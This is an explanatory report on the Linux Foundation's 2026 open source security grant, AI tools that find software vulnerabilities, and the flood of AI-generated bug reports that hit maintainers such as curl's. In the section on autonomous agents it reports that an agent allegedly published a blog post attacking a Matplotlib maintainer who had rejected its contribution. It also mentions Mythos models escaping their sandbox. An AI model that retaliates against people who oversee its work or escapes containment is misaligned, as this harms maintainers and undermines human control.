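# The Linux Foundation's $12.5 Million Grant for Open Source Security (March 2026)

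## The March 2026 announcement and the terms it uses

On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help the people who maintain open source software handle a growing number of security flaw reports. Many of these reports come from artificial intelligence (AI) tools. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, several of which also build AI models that find such flaws.

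The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that supports open source projects, including the Linux operating system and Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many computers. Two of its bodies, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Alpha-Omega, manage the grant. In OpenSSF, companies and developers work on shared security tools, guidance and standards. Alpha-Omega is a fund that has given grants for open source security since 2022.

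The Linux Foundation (2026) said in its press release that AI has made it much faster to find flaws in open source code, and that maintainers now receive more findings than ever without the resources or tools to sort and fix them. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF promised to work directly with maintainers and to fit new security tools into the way each project already works.

Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, presented the grant as an expansion of the fund's existing work of paying for security audits and placing security experts inside open source communities. Winser wanted to bring "maintainer-centric AI security assistance" to hundreds of thousands of projects. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), was more guarded. "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem," Kroah-Hartman said in the announcement, and blamed AI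 tools for the problem. He thought OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers process the reports. OpenSSF (2026) repeated his point about grant funding in its own post that day.

### What the release left out

The press release contains no breakdown by donor, timetable, list of deliverables or measure of success. Only AWS disclosed its share, $2.5 million. The Linux Foundation did not say how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would divide the money.

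*Scaling Open Source Security with AI*, a blog post Alpha-Omega published the same day, was more specific and set three objectives for the fund. The first was to help critical projects use AI to find and fix exploitable flaws quickly. The second was to help at least 10,000 critical projects apply advanced AI security tools before attackers could widely obtain the same capabilities. The third was for at least 100,000 maintainers to know about such tools and be able to use them well. None of these has a target date, and the post contains no test for whether a maintainer can use a tool well. Divided evenly among 10,000 projects, the whole grant comes to $1,250 each, so the second objective is plausible only if most projects get shared tools and guidance rather than individual attention. Alpha-Omega seems to have had this in mind, since it wrote of mechanisms that could scale beyond one-off engagements.

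It is also unclear how much of a head start remained. AWS wrote on its blog that potential attackers already had equal access to powerful AI models. If so, the second objective was already partly unachievable when Alpha-Omega published it, at least for the models then on general sale.

The partners also emphasized different kinds of work. AWS wrote about helping maintainers confirm and fix real flaws while filtering out poor reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), writing for Google in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, described moving beyond discovery to getting fixes deployed. Kroah-Hartman told IT Brew, in *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026), that the money might support bug-fixing tools that developers run on their own machines. These aims are compatible, but Alpha-Omega's first objective includes finding more flaws, and each flaw found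 creates more work. Whether the grant reduces the workload therefore depends a good deal on how much of it funds work after discovery.

Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF both wrote that success would depend on whether maintainers could use AI to reduce risk and fix serious flaws faster, not on how much AI the two organizations introduced. This is a sensible standard, but neither gave a baseline for measuring improvement.

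### Why companies depend on a few maintainers

Source code is the text programmers write, which computers turn into a running program. Red Hat explains that software is open source only if its licence gives others the legal right to use, modify and redistribute that code. A company that needs to handle encryption or read image files can therefore build an existing component into its product. That component usually relies on others, which rely on others again, and programmers call all of these the product's dependencies. Many of them end up in the product without anyone at the company choosing them.

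The security company Black Duck audits commercial software for open source components. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reports Black Duck's 2026 finding that nearly every codebase it examined contained them, with well over a thousand in the average one. The grant's donors use open source software too. IT Brew gives the examples of Google, whose Android system is built on Linux; OpenAI, which runs its large models on Kubernetes; and Amazon, whose cloud customers can run Linux.

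Many of these components have very few maintainers. Tim Mackey of Black Duck told Help Net Security that teams of fewer than five maintain the vast majority of open source projects. Kroah-Hartman told IT Brew that even the 500 most used projects usually have between one and five developers. The two figures are consistent, but both are impressions from experienced people rather than counts.

A maintainer is a person, often an unpaid volunteer, who reviews changes to an open source project, fixes problems and releases new versions. Most changes arrive as pull requests, which are edits to the code that anyone may propose. The maintainer asks for corrections and decides whether to accept each one. Maintainers also answer questions and deal with reports from strangers who think they have found a security problem. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*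 describes one-person projects that become critical infrastructure overnight without the person realising it. Businesses that rely on such a project usually have no contract with its maintainer. As Mackey put it, there is no product manager in charge and no support department to complain to.

### One vulnerability from discovery to public record

To see what a maintainer has to do when someone reports a security problem, suppose that two volunteers maintain Foldaway, an invented library (a reusable piece of code) that unpacks compressed archives. Thousands of websites use it to open files that their visitors upload. Foldaway saves each file in an archive under the name it has there, in a folder that the website has set aside. A researcher notices that Foldaway never checks these names. If a name begins with the characters that mean "go up one folder", Foldaway saves the file outside the folder,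 so an attacker could overwrite part of the website's own program.

This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something they should not be able to do. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines it more formally as a flaw that, when exploited, harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. This means the attacker can read data, alter it or stop the system from working. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. If Foldaway displayed the wrong date next to a file, users might be annoyed, but an attacker would gain nothing.

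To make the case convincing, the researcher builds a small archive that makes Foldaway unpack a harmless text file into the wrong folder. The archive is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can trigger the claimed vulnerability.

**The private report.** The researcher sends Foldaway's maintainers a security report, a message (usually private) telling a project that someone believes they have found a vulnerability. Some projects run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting valid vulnerabilities. Foldaway has none, which is normal. *Handling Vulnerability Reports* (2026), a guide from CNCF, the Linux Foundation body that hosts Kubernetes, says small and medium-sized projects need not offer one. The researcher would be content with a fix and some public credit.

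The researcher keeps the message private because a public one would also inform attackers. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* compares this to telling a household that its front door lock is faulty instead of leaving a note for passers-by. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The reporter and the project keep a vulnerability private for an agreed time, called the embargo, so that the project can release a fix first. GitHub offers projects a private inbox for these reports, but maintainers must change their notification settings to be alerted to new ones. Foldaway's maintainers have changed theirs, and they acknowledge the message within a day or two, as OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends.

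Next comes **triage**, in which the maintainers decide whether the report is valid, new, within the project's scope and urgent. They run the proof of concept on a spare machine and find the text file in the wrong place, so the report is valid. They search earlier reports and find no duplicate. The problem is in scope because Foldaway is supposed to unpack archives safely, and it is urgent because websites open archives from strangers.

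Often the reported flaw is not a vulnerability. It may be an ordinary bug, which OpenSSF suggests asking the reporter to file publicly, a deliberate design choice or a request for a new feature. A false positive is a finding that a tool or reporter wrongly presents as a vulnerability. GitHub advises maintainers to check the details again before rejecting a report, ask the reporter for more information and write down their reasons. A wrong report can therefore take as long to deal with as a right one. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, spoke of two to eight hours of unplanned work for a maintainer. Most reports may be wrong. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports JavaScript projects, found that two of these projects, Express and Lodash, reject 70 to 90% of the reports they receive.

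Once they have confirmed the flaw, the maintainers and the researcher agree on an **embargo**, a period during which they keep it secret. According to OpenSSF's guide, a private mailing list for makers of Linux distributions allows at most 14 days, while the CERT Coordination Center, which mediates between reporters and software makers, publishes after 45 days even if there is no fix. Google allows 90 days, and OpenSSF applies the same maximum when it reports flaws to others. During the embargo, an attacker may discover the flaw independently while users don't know they are at risk, and once the embargo ends, every attacker can learn of the flaw. The guide adds that without a deadline, many suppliers have left their users exposed. Foldaway's maintainers ask for 30 days, and the researcher accepts.

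Some projects have loosened this arrangement. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, stopped requiring an embargo for most of its patches in the second quarter of 2026. Under the old rules, its developers could not test a fix until an embargo began, and fixes written weeks earlier would then fail their tests just before release. They can now test a fix on the day a report comes in, on a system that only the project's collaborators can see.

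Foldaway's maintainers write a patch, a small change to the code that makes the library refuse any file name leading outside the chosen folder. Normally they would post it for anyone to review, but an attacker who saw it could guess what it repairs, so they work in a private copy of the project. Working privately means fewer people check the patch. The project's usual automated tests also do not run on GitHub's private copies, so the maintainers run them on their own computers. They avoid changing how other programs call Foldaway, because users put off updates that break their own software.

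The maintainers then request a **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier and record for one known vulnerability. Only an authorised CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can issue one. GitHub, which is a CNA, compares the identifier to a serial number that lets developers and automated scanners refer to the same flaw. An answer takes one to three days. Meanwhile, the maintainers and the researcher answer a list of questions to produce a severity score.

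A flaw with a CVE is not necessarily dangerous. According to IT Brew, the security company Mondoo counted 5,803 CVEs for the Linux kernel in 2025, and attackers had exploited one of them. The total is large partly because the kernel's developers became a CNA in 2024 and, as Help Net Security reports, have since assigned thousands of CVEs to their own code. A rise in CVEs may therefore reflect more diligent record-keeping as well as more flaws.

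The maintainers release the new version of Foldaway on a Tuesday, which gives users time to act before the weekend. At the same time, they publish a security advisory, the project's public notice of a vulnerability and its fix. It names the affected versions, describes the possible harm and explains how to update. The CVE record also becomes public, and scanning tools begin to alert companies whose products contain the old version.

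The guides differ somewhat on how much to reveal at this point. CNCF suggests holding back the proof of concept until the fix has been available for a while. OpenSSF's contributors think withholding details gains a few days at most, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw themselves.

Users still have to install the update, and many will be slow to do so. Black Duck found that more than nine in ten of the codebases it audited contained components that were several years out of date or showed no recent development activity. A website that keeps the old version of Foldaway is in more danger after the release than before it, because attackers now know where to find the flaw.

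## How AI systems find security flaws in open source code

The researcher in the Foldaway example found the flaw by reading the code and noticing that a check was missing. Security specialists call this a manual audit. A good auditor can find almost any kind of flaw, because a person can work out what code is meant to do and compare that with what it does. But manual audits are slow. Large projects have millions of lines of code, and AWS says finding, confirming, reporting and fixing flaws often took many months.

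Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this reading. They have found flaws that two older automated methods, static analysis and fuzzing, missed for years.

### Static analysis and fuzzing

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, mostly by searching for patterns that have caused security flaws before. They can cover a whole project in minutes, but they miss flaws that match no known pattern. They also raise many false alarms because they often can't tell whether code elsewhere already makes a suspicious line safe. One might flag every place where Foldaway saves a file, leaving Foldaway's maintainers to work out which are unsafe.

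Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. It works well, but it can find only the flaws that those inputs trigger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses and one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. The mistake matters only when a video frame has a structure that no ordinary video would have, which is probably why years of fuzzing missed it.

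Fuzzing is also a poor way to find flaws that cause no crash. If a fuzzer gave Foldaway an archive with a file name leading outside the chosen folder, Foldaway would save the file normally and the fuzzer would not detect a problem. In a logic bug like this, the software runs smoothly but breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. AI can look for these bugs too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to do this and found that the simplest methods worked best.

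### An AI search, step by step

To find security flaws in a project, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic put a copy of it in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and start an AI agent there. An agent is a language model that can run programs and act on the results.

The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only lists fixed values gets a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet or checks who a user is might get a 5. The researchers then start many agents, beginning with the highest-rated files. Each agent starts on a different file, which keeps them from reporting the same flaw hundreds of times. In Foldaway, the file that unpacks archives would come near the top.

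Each agent receives a paragraph of instructions that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. It reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. Anthropic told The Hacker News (2026) that its models look at past fixes to find similar unfixed mistakes, and work out which input would break a piece of logic. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that the company's commercial scanner also follows data between files. An agent examining Foldaway could trace a file name from the archive to the point where the library saves the file, and notice that no code checks the name along the way.

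At this stage the agent has only a guess, so it builds a test and runs the program. For Foldaway, the test would be an archive like the one the human researcher made. If the test fails, the agent can add code that records what the program is doing, revise its guess and try again.

The agent also needs a reliable way to tell whether a test succeeded. When a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects this memory error as it happens. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives when using it on FFmpeg. No comparable general tool exists for logic bugs, so someone has to define what failure would look like, such as a new file outside Foldaway's folder. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of trusted check a "task verifier" and reports that Claude works best when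 it has one.

If the agent can reproduce the flaw, it writes a report with a proof of concept and instructions for repeating the test. A second agent then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pursue. This filters out real flaws that would affect almost no one. The check is weaker than human review because the second agent runs on the same model and may make the same mistakes.

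Some agents also propose a patch. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend testing that the original proof of concept no longer works and that the program's other features still work. A patch that passes both tests may still be bad, and they advise maintainers to review it as closely as a patch from any other outsider.

The computing cost is modest. Carlini and colleagues ran their procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. This revealed a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 30 to 60, the average is at most a few hundred dollars per finding. That excludes the wages of the people who check the results, and the researchers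 do not state how many of the OpenBSD findings proved valid, so the cost per confirmed vulnerability could be much higher.

### Why untested findings become noise

A language model can write a convincing account of a flaw whether or not the flaw exists. If another part of Foldaway did clean up file names and the agent had not read it, the report would be wrong but just as persuasive, and only a test would reveal the mistake. If the agent does not run that test, the maintainer has to. One person with an AI tool can generate many reports in a night, so the time spent testing them adds up quickly.

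*rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026), an August post to the public open source security mailing list oss-security, describes an AI-assisted search for security flaws in packages written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent most memory errors. The search also covered larger programs that use Rust, including parts of the Chromium browser and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Sergei G required every suspected flaw to be reproduced against the real package or program, and discarded or downgraded those without a working proof of concept before they reached maintainers. He attributed most of the noise in AI-assisted security work to findings based only on reading code.

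Sergei G confirmed 63 findings this way, sent 71 reports and counted 33 merged fixes or other resolutions. The findings included crashes, inputs that make a program extremely slow and ordinary logic bugs, so code written in a language that prevents memory errors can still contain many bugs. The post doesn't give the number of candidates that failed the test, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from it. It also doesn't explain why there were more reports than confirmed findings. The post is good evidence that the method can produce useful reports, but weaker evidence of how many false positives the test removed.

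Reproducing a bug does not prove that it is a vulnerability either. In early 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to search Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time Anthropic's staff had confirmed and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to submit all its findings in bulk, including crashes that might have no security implications, and Anthropic eventually sent 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were true positives. Ben Asher and colleagues count 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and acknowledge that some of the test cases did not matter for security.

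Both accounts can be right, because a crash can be real without being useful to an attacker. But by these figures, only about one in five of the 112 reports concerned a vulnerability. Mozilla has paid staff and had agreed to sort through the rest. A volunteer who received the same reports without asking for them might find them less useful.

Mozilla's engineers named three things that helped them trust the reports: a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch.

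### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 500 flaws

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and announced that it had already found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open source code. AWS cited this result when it explained the Linux Foundation grant the following month.

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic's red team, which tests what the company's models can do, ran the search. The team gave the model Python, debuggers and fuzzers in an isolated environment, but no specialist instructions. People, including Anthropic staff, checked each flaw in the total. Some were in projects that had run fuzzers for years, and TechRadar reports that these flaws had gone unnoticed for decades.

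The count of 500 flaws is more meaningful than a raw count of AI output because people checked them, but it leaves out the wrong candidates they had to reject. At that time, Anthropic was still reporting the flaws and had only begun to see patches.

On CyberGym, an academic test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, language models went from solving under 20% of cases at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The score is a limited measure of accuracy because reproducing known vulnerabilities is easier than finding new ones, and it doesn't include a false-positive rate for searches of unfamiliar code. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a model may remember a published flaw from its training data, so they turned to searching for unknown flaws in real software.

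### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. The company was worried mainly about exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had exploited Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this and attributed the increase to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

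Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws. Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google-backed service that fuzzes open source software, and graded each run's worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, while Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully updated programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

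Anthropic instead offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with AWS, Google and Microsoft, which had also funded the March grant. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, as well as donations to open source organisations. Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, stressed that maintainers would get free access, since advanced security tools had until then been a luxury for organisations with large budgets.

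Access widened quickly. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners at first, and in June Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August the company added a successor model, Mythos 5, to its Claude Security scanner (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By October it had merged Glasswing and another access scheme into three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). It released the newest version, Mythos 5.2, in November and told Kovacs that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

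Glasswing's partners search their own software, while Anthropic searches open source projects. By May 22 the partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the false-positive rate was lower than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Outsiders can check little of the partners' total, because companies often fix their own products without publishing details.

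### What a "found" count includes

Anthropic's search of open source projects is easier to follow because the company publishes a dashboard of its results. Openwall (2026), which hosts the oss-security list, preserved some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
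| Reported without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by the project | 97 | 629 |

The largest figure, 37,966 candidates, is the least informative because it measures only how much the models generated. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability that Claude produced before anyone checked it. Many of the candidates may therefore be wrong, harmless or already known.

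Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009 as real, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample, and there is no good reason to apply the same rate to the rest. A confirmed finding may also be of no use to the project. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, perhaps because attackers can't reach the affected code.

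Human review is slow, and Anthropic had confirmed many flaws that it had not yet had time to report. It sent most of its reports without independent review, often because maintainers had asked for them in that form. In October, Anthropic opened *OSS Scanner*, a free service that sends enrolled projects reports directly from its models. The service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

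Some evidence suggests that these unreviewed reports are much less accurate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. At least 56% were therefore not vulnerabilities in the maintainers' view, compared with about 6% of the findings that the outside firms reviewed. curl is only one heavily tested project, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the figure rests on a LinkedIn post that KIberblick could not view. The result cannot safely be generalised to all unreviewed reports, but the gap is large enough to make the 94.2% a poor guide to their accuracy.

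The models also seem to overrate how serious their findings are. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. But by May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but downgraded nearly a third of those, leaving 1,094 rated high or critical. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

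Fixes are a better measure of benefit, though they take time. Projects had fixed about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and compares them with all 37,966 candidates. KIberblick traced the 217 to a status label in Anthropic's public ledger. The higher count of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers fixed but the ledger doesn't mark as fixed. Comparing either number with all the candidates is misleading, since maintainers never received most of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may help explain its harsh reading, but the 1,654 duplicates it counted in the ledger are a good reason to treat totals with caution. Anthropic lowered some of its November figures after discovering that many reports duplicated its own earlier findings.

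VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. The other 440 may still have been dangerous, because finding a flaw early is meant to let developers fix it before anyone exploits it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic had published totals without the details needed to check them. The company's ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short code calculated from the full description, which readers can later use to confirm that nobody has changed the description. They must still wait for the details to judge whether the flaw is real.

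### Google's and OpenAI's tools

Google has separate tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Big Sleep, from its AI lab Google DeepMind and its security team Project Zero, looks for unknown ones. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports an early batch of 20, including some in FFmpeg and the image library ImageMagick.

Google DeepMind (2025) built CodeMender to patch new vulnerabilities and to rewrite existing code so that whole classes of flaw can no longer occur. According to SecurityBrief UK, it looks for the root cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it before a human reviews it. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Anthropic's number is much larger, but it is a count of candidate flaws rather than completed repairs.

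In early 2026, Google engineers built a system that uses the company's Gemini model to search the Chrome browser's code for security flaws. Paganini (2026) reports in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* that they fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined.

OpenAI introduced a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025. TechInformed reports that Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and fix flaws.

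Chrome's engineers could fix so much partly because they control the code and Google pays them to work on it. Similarly, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were mostly fixing their own code, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

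## How AI-generated reports overload maintainers

Anthropic can slow down when maintainers ask, because it is a single sender. Most projects get reports from many senders who don't know about one another. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it one before. Maintainers therefore have no particular person to ask to slow down.

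Until early 2026, maintainers complained mostly that AI-written reports were worthless. Since then the reports have become much more accurate, and maintainers now complain that there are too many to handle.

### Worthless reports, up to early 2026

Programmers call low-quality AI-generated material AI slop. A slop security report looks plausible but describes no real vulnerability. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October talk, examines one such report. Its sender described a faulty function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen and a made-up session with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program.

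Anyone can submit an AI-generated security report in minutes by pasting a chatbot's answer into a project's reporting form. Maintainers have to look for the function it names and try to reproduce the crash it describes before they can reject it.

Stenberg's slides cite an example of this cost difference from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each came to $128,000 of engineers' time, so each finding cost about nine cents to produce and $36 to check. The exact ratio may not hold for open source projects, since the example comes from a security software vendor and involves a business application. But maintainers are worse off in one way, because other people decide how many findings they receive.

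curl has the best public records of what this does to a small team. Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Seven experienced maintainers deal with the security reports. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report occupied three or four of them, for anything from half an hour to three hours each. One report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg works on curl full time, but his colleagues do not, and he thought some might have only three hours a week for it. One bad report could use up all of that, and curl had just received eight reports in a week.

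By July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions to curl's bug bounty were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from 15% over the bounty's first six years. For those six years, Stenberg counted 78 confirmed vulnerabilities among 520 reports. Another 104 reports described ordinary bugs, and he had marked only 11 as AI slop.

AI probably doesn't account for the whole decline. If a fifth of the 2025 reports were slop and a twentieth were valid, three quarters were neither, and some of those would have been ordinary bugs or honest mistakes. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", reports that were just as useless but showed no clear sign of AI, though he often suspected it.

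### How bounties encouraged slop

curl had offered a bounty since April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes. By July 2025 it had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, roughly $1,100 each. When finding a flaw took days of skilled work, this was a fair way to persuade people to look. It works badly when a report takes minutes to write. Even if only one slop report in a hundred earned the average reward, the sender would make about $11 per report, and the cost of the other 99 would fall on the maintainers.

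Stenberg found HackerOne's defences weak. The company lowers the reputation of users whose reports a project rejects, but a newcomer has no reputation to lose and can later open another account. He also considered charging a fee that curl would refund for proper reports. The fee seemed hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it.

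The remaining option was to end the rewards. In 2025, Stenberg worried that this would drive away some skilled professionals along with the opportunists, and that it might not stop the slop, because many senders seemed to believe they were helping.

### The hours behind each real flaw

On average, the time maintainers spend for each real flaw equals the handling time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid. When that share falls, the time per real flaw rises by a larger percentage.

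Suppose each report takes two hours to check. If 15% of reports are valid, maintainers spend about 13 hours (2 ÷ 0.15) for each real flaw. If only 5% are valid, they spend 40 hours (2 ÷ 0.05), and the extra 27 hours go to checking invalid reports.

Two hours is an assumption. Stenberg's range of 1.5 to 12 hours would give 30 to 240 hours per flaw at 5%. The true average was probably towards the lower end. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that his team quickly dismissed most reports, but that assessing one that might have merit could take several days.

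### Agents that send reports by themselves

Axios explained in early 2026 that almost anyone could set up OpenClaw, an open source AI agent, to search projects for bugs and submit the reports automatically. People no longer had to paste a chatbot's answer into a form for each report.

Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month, but that some projects were now getting hundreds at a time. He estimated that each report takes two to eight hours. At that rate, 100 reports would take one person five to twenty working weeks. Robinson did not name the projects, so his account is an informed impression rather than a count.

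He had also noticed that many senders could no longer answer follow-up questions about the flaws they had reported. A maintainer who doubts a report would normally ask the sender to explain it, but if the sender doesn't understand it, the maintainer has to work it out alone.

Some projects responded by banning people who submit bad AI-generated reports, but an agent's reaction to rejection can create more work. Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's code contribution because the project did not accept submissions from agents. According to Axios, the agent then allegedly published a blog post accusing him of "ego and insecurity", and apologised the next day. The incident was unusual and did not involve a security report. Most agent-written submissions at the time went to well-known projects, which have more people to handle them. James Ranson,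 who maintains a smaller project, Trickster, told Axios that he and others were praying not to be next.

### curl ends its bounty

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced on January 26 that the program would close at the end of the month. The curl maintainers explained in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that offering rewards tempts people to report invented problems, which overloads the team.

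According to Stenberg's own posts, curl kept accepting reports in February, but through GitHub. On February 25, he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that this had been a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1. Axios instead describes a one-month hiatus before Stenberg reopened submissions through HackerOne. curl has not brought back the rewards, and Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, says Stenberg ended the paid scheme permanently.

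GitHub's private inbox lacked features that curl's team needed. GitHub sent the full text of each report by email, which could leak a flaw before the team had fixed it. The team couldn't publish rejected reports, label reports as slop, or discuss a report without its sender seeing the discussion. These are fairly basic needs for a project that receives many reports, and many smaller projects use the same inbox.

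It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty helped. Reports fell in February, but Stenberg (2026), in the February 12 issue of his newsletter *Daniel's week*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions, and slop had already reached the new inbox. curl had also changed platforms when it ended the bounty. When it went back to HackerOne in March, the number of reports rose again but slop largely did not return, so the rewards may have been a large part of the problem. But AI models were also improving, and other projects that were not part of curl's experiment saw the same change in quality.

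### Accurate reports in bulk, since spring 2026

Stenberg had begun to think better of AI tools well before this. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep sent curl the first accurate report of a vulnerability that he believed AI had helped find. The next month, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with a tool called ZeroPath. curl's maintainers made about 50 fixes from that list. Rogers then sent two more lists, and with the findings of Stanislav Fort from the security company Aisle, the total passed 400.

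Stenberg praised AI tools and condemned AI slop in the same few months of 2025, so Robinson oversimplified when he told Poireault that people like Stenberg had turned "180 degrees" on AI since spring 2026. The lists from Rogers and Fort were useful because the senders knew the field and obvious false positives were rare. The change in 2026 was that strangers began sending reports of similar quality.

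In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem for curl. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. The table applies the earlier assumption of two hours per report to Stenberg's figures.

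| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Hours per week | Hours per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 1.7 | 15% | 3 | 13 |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 4 | 40 |
| Spring 2026 | At least 7 | 15–16% | At least 14 | 13 |

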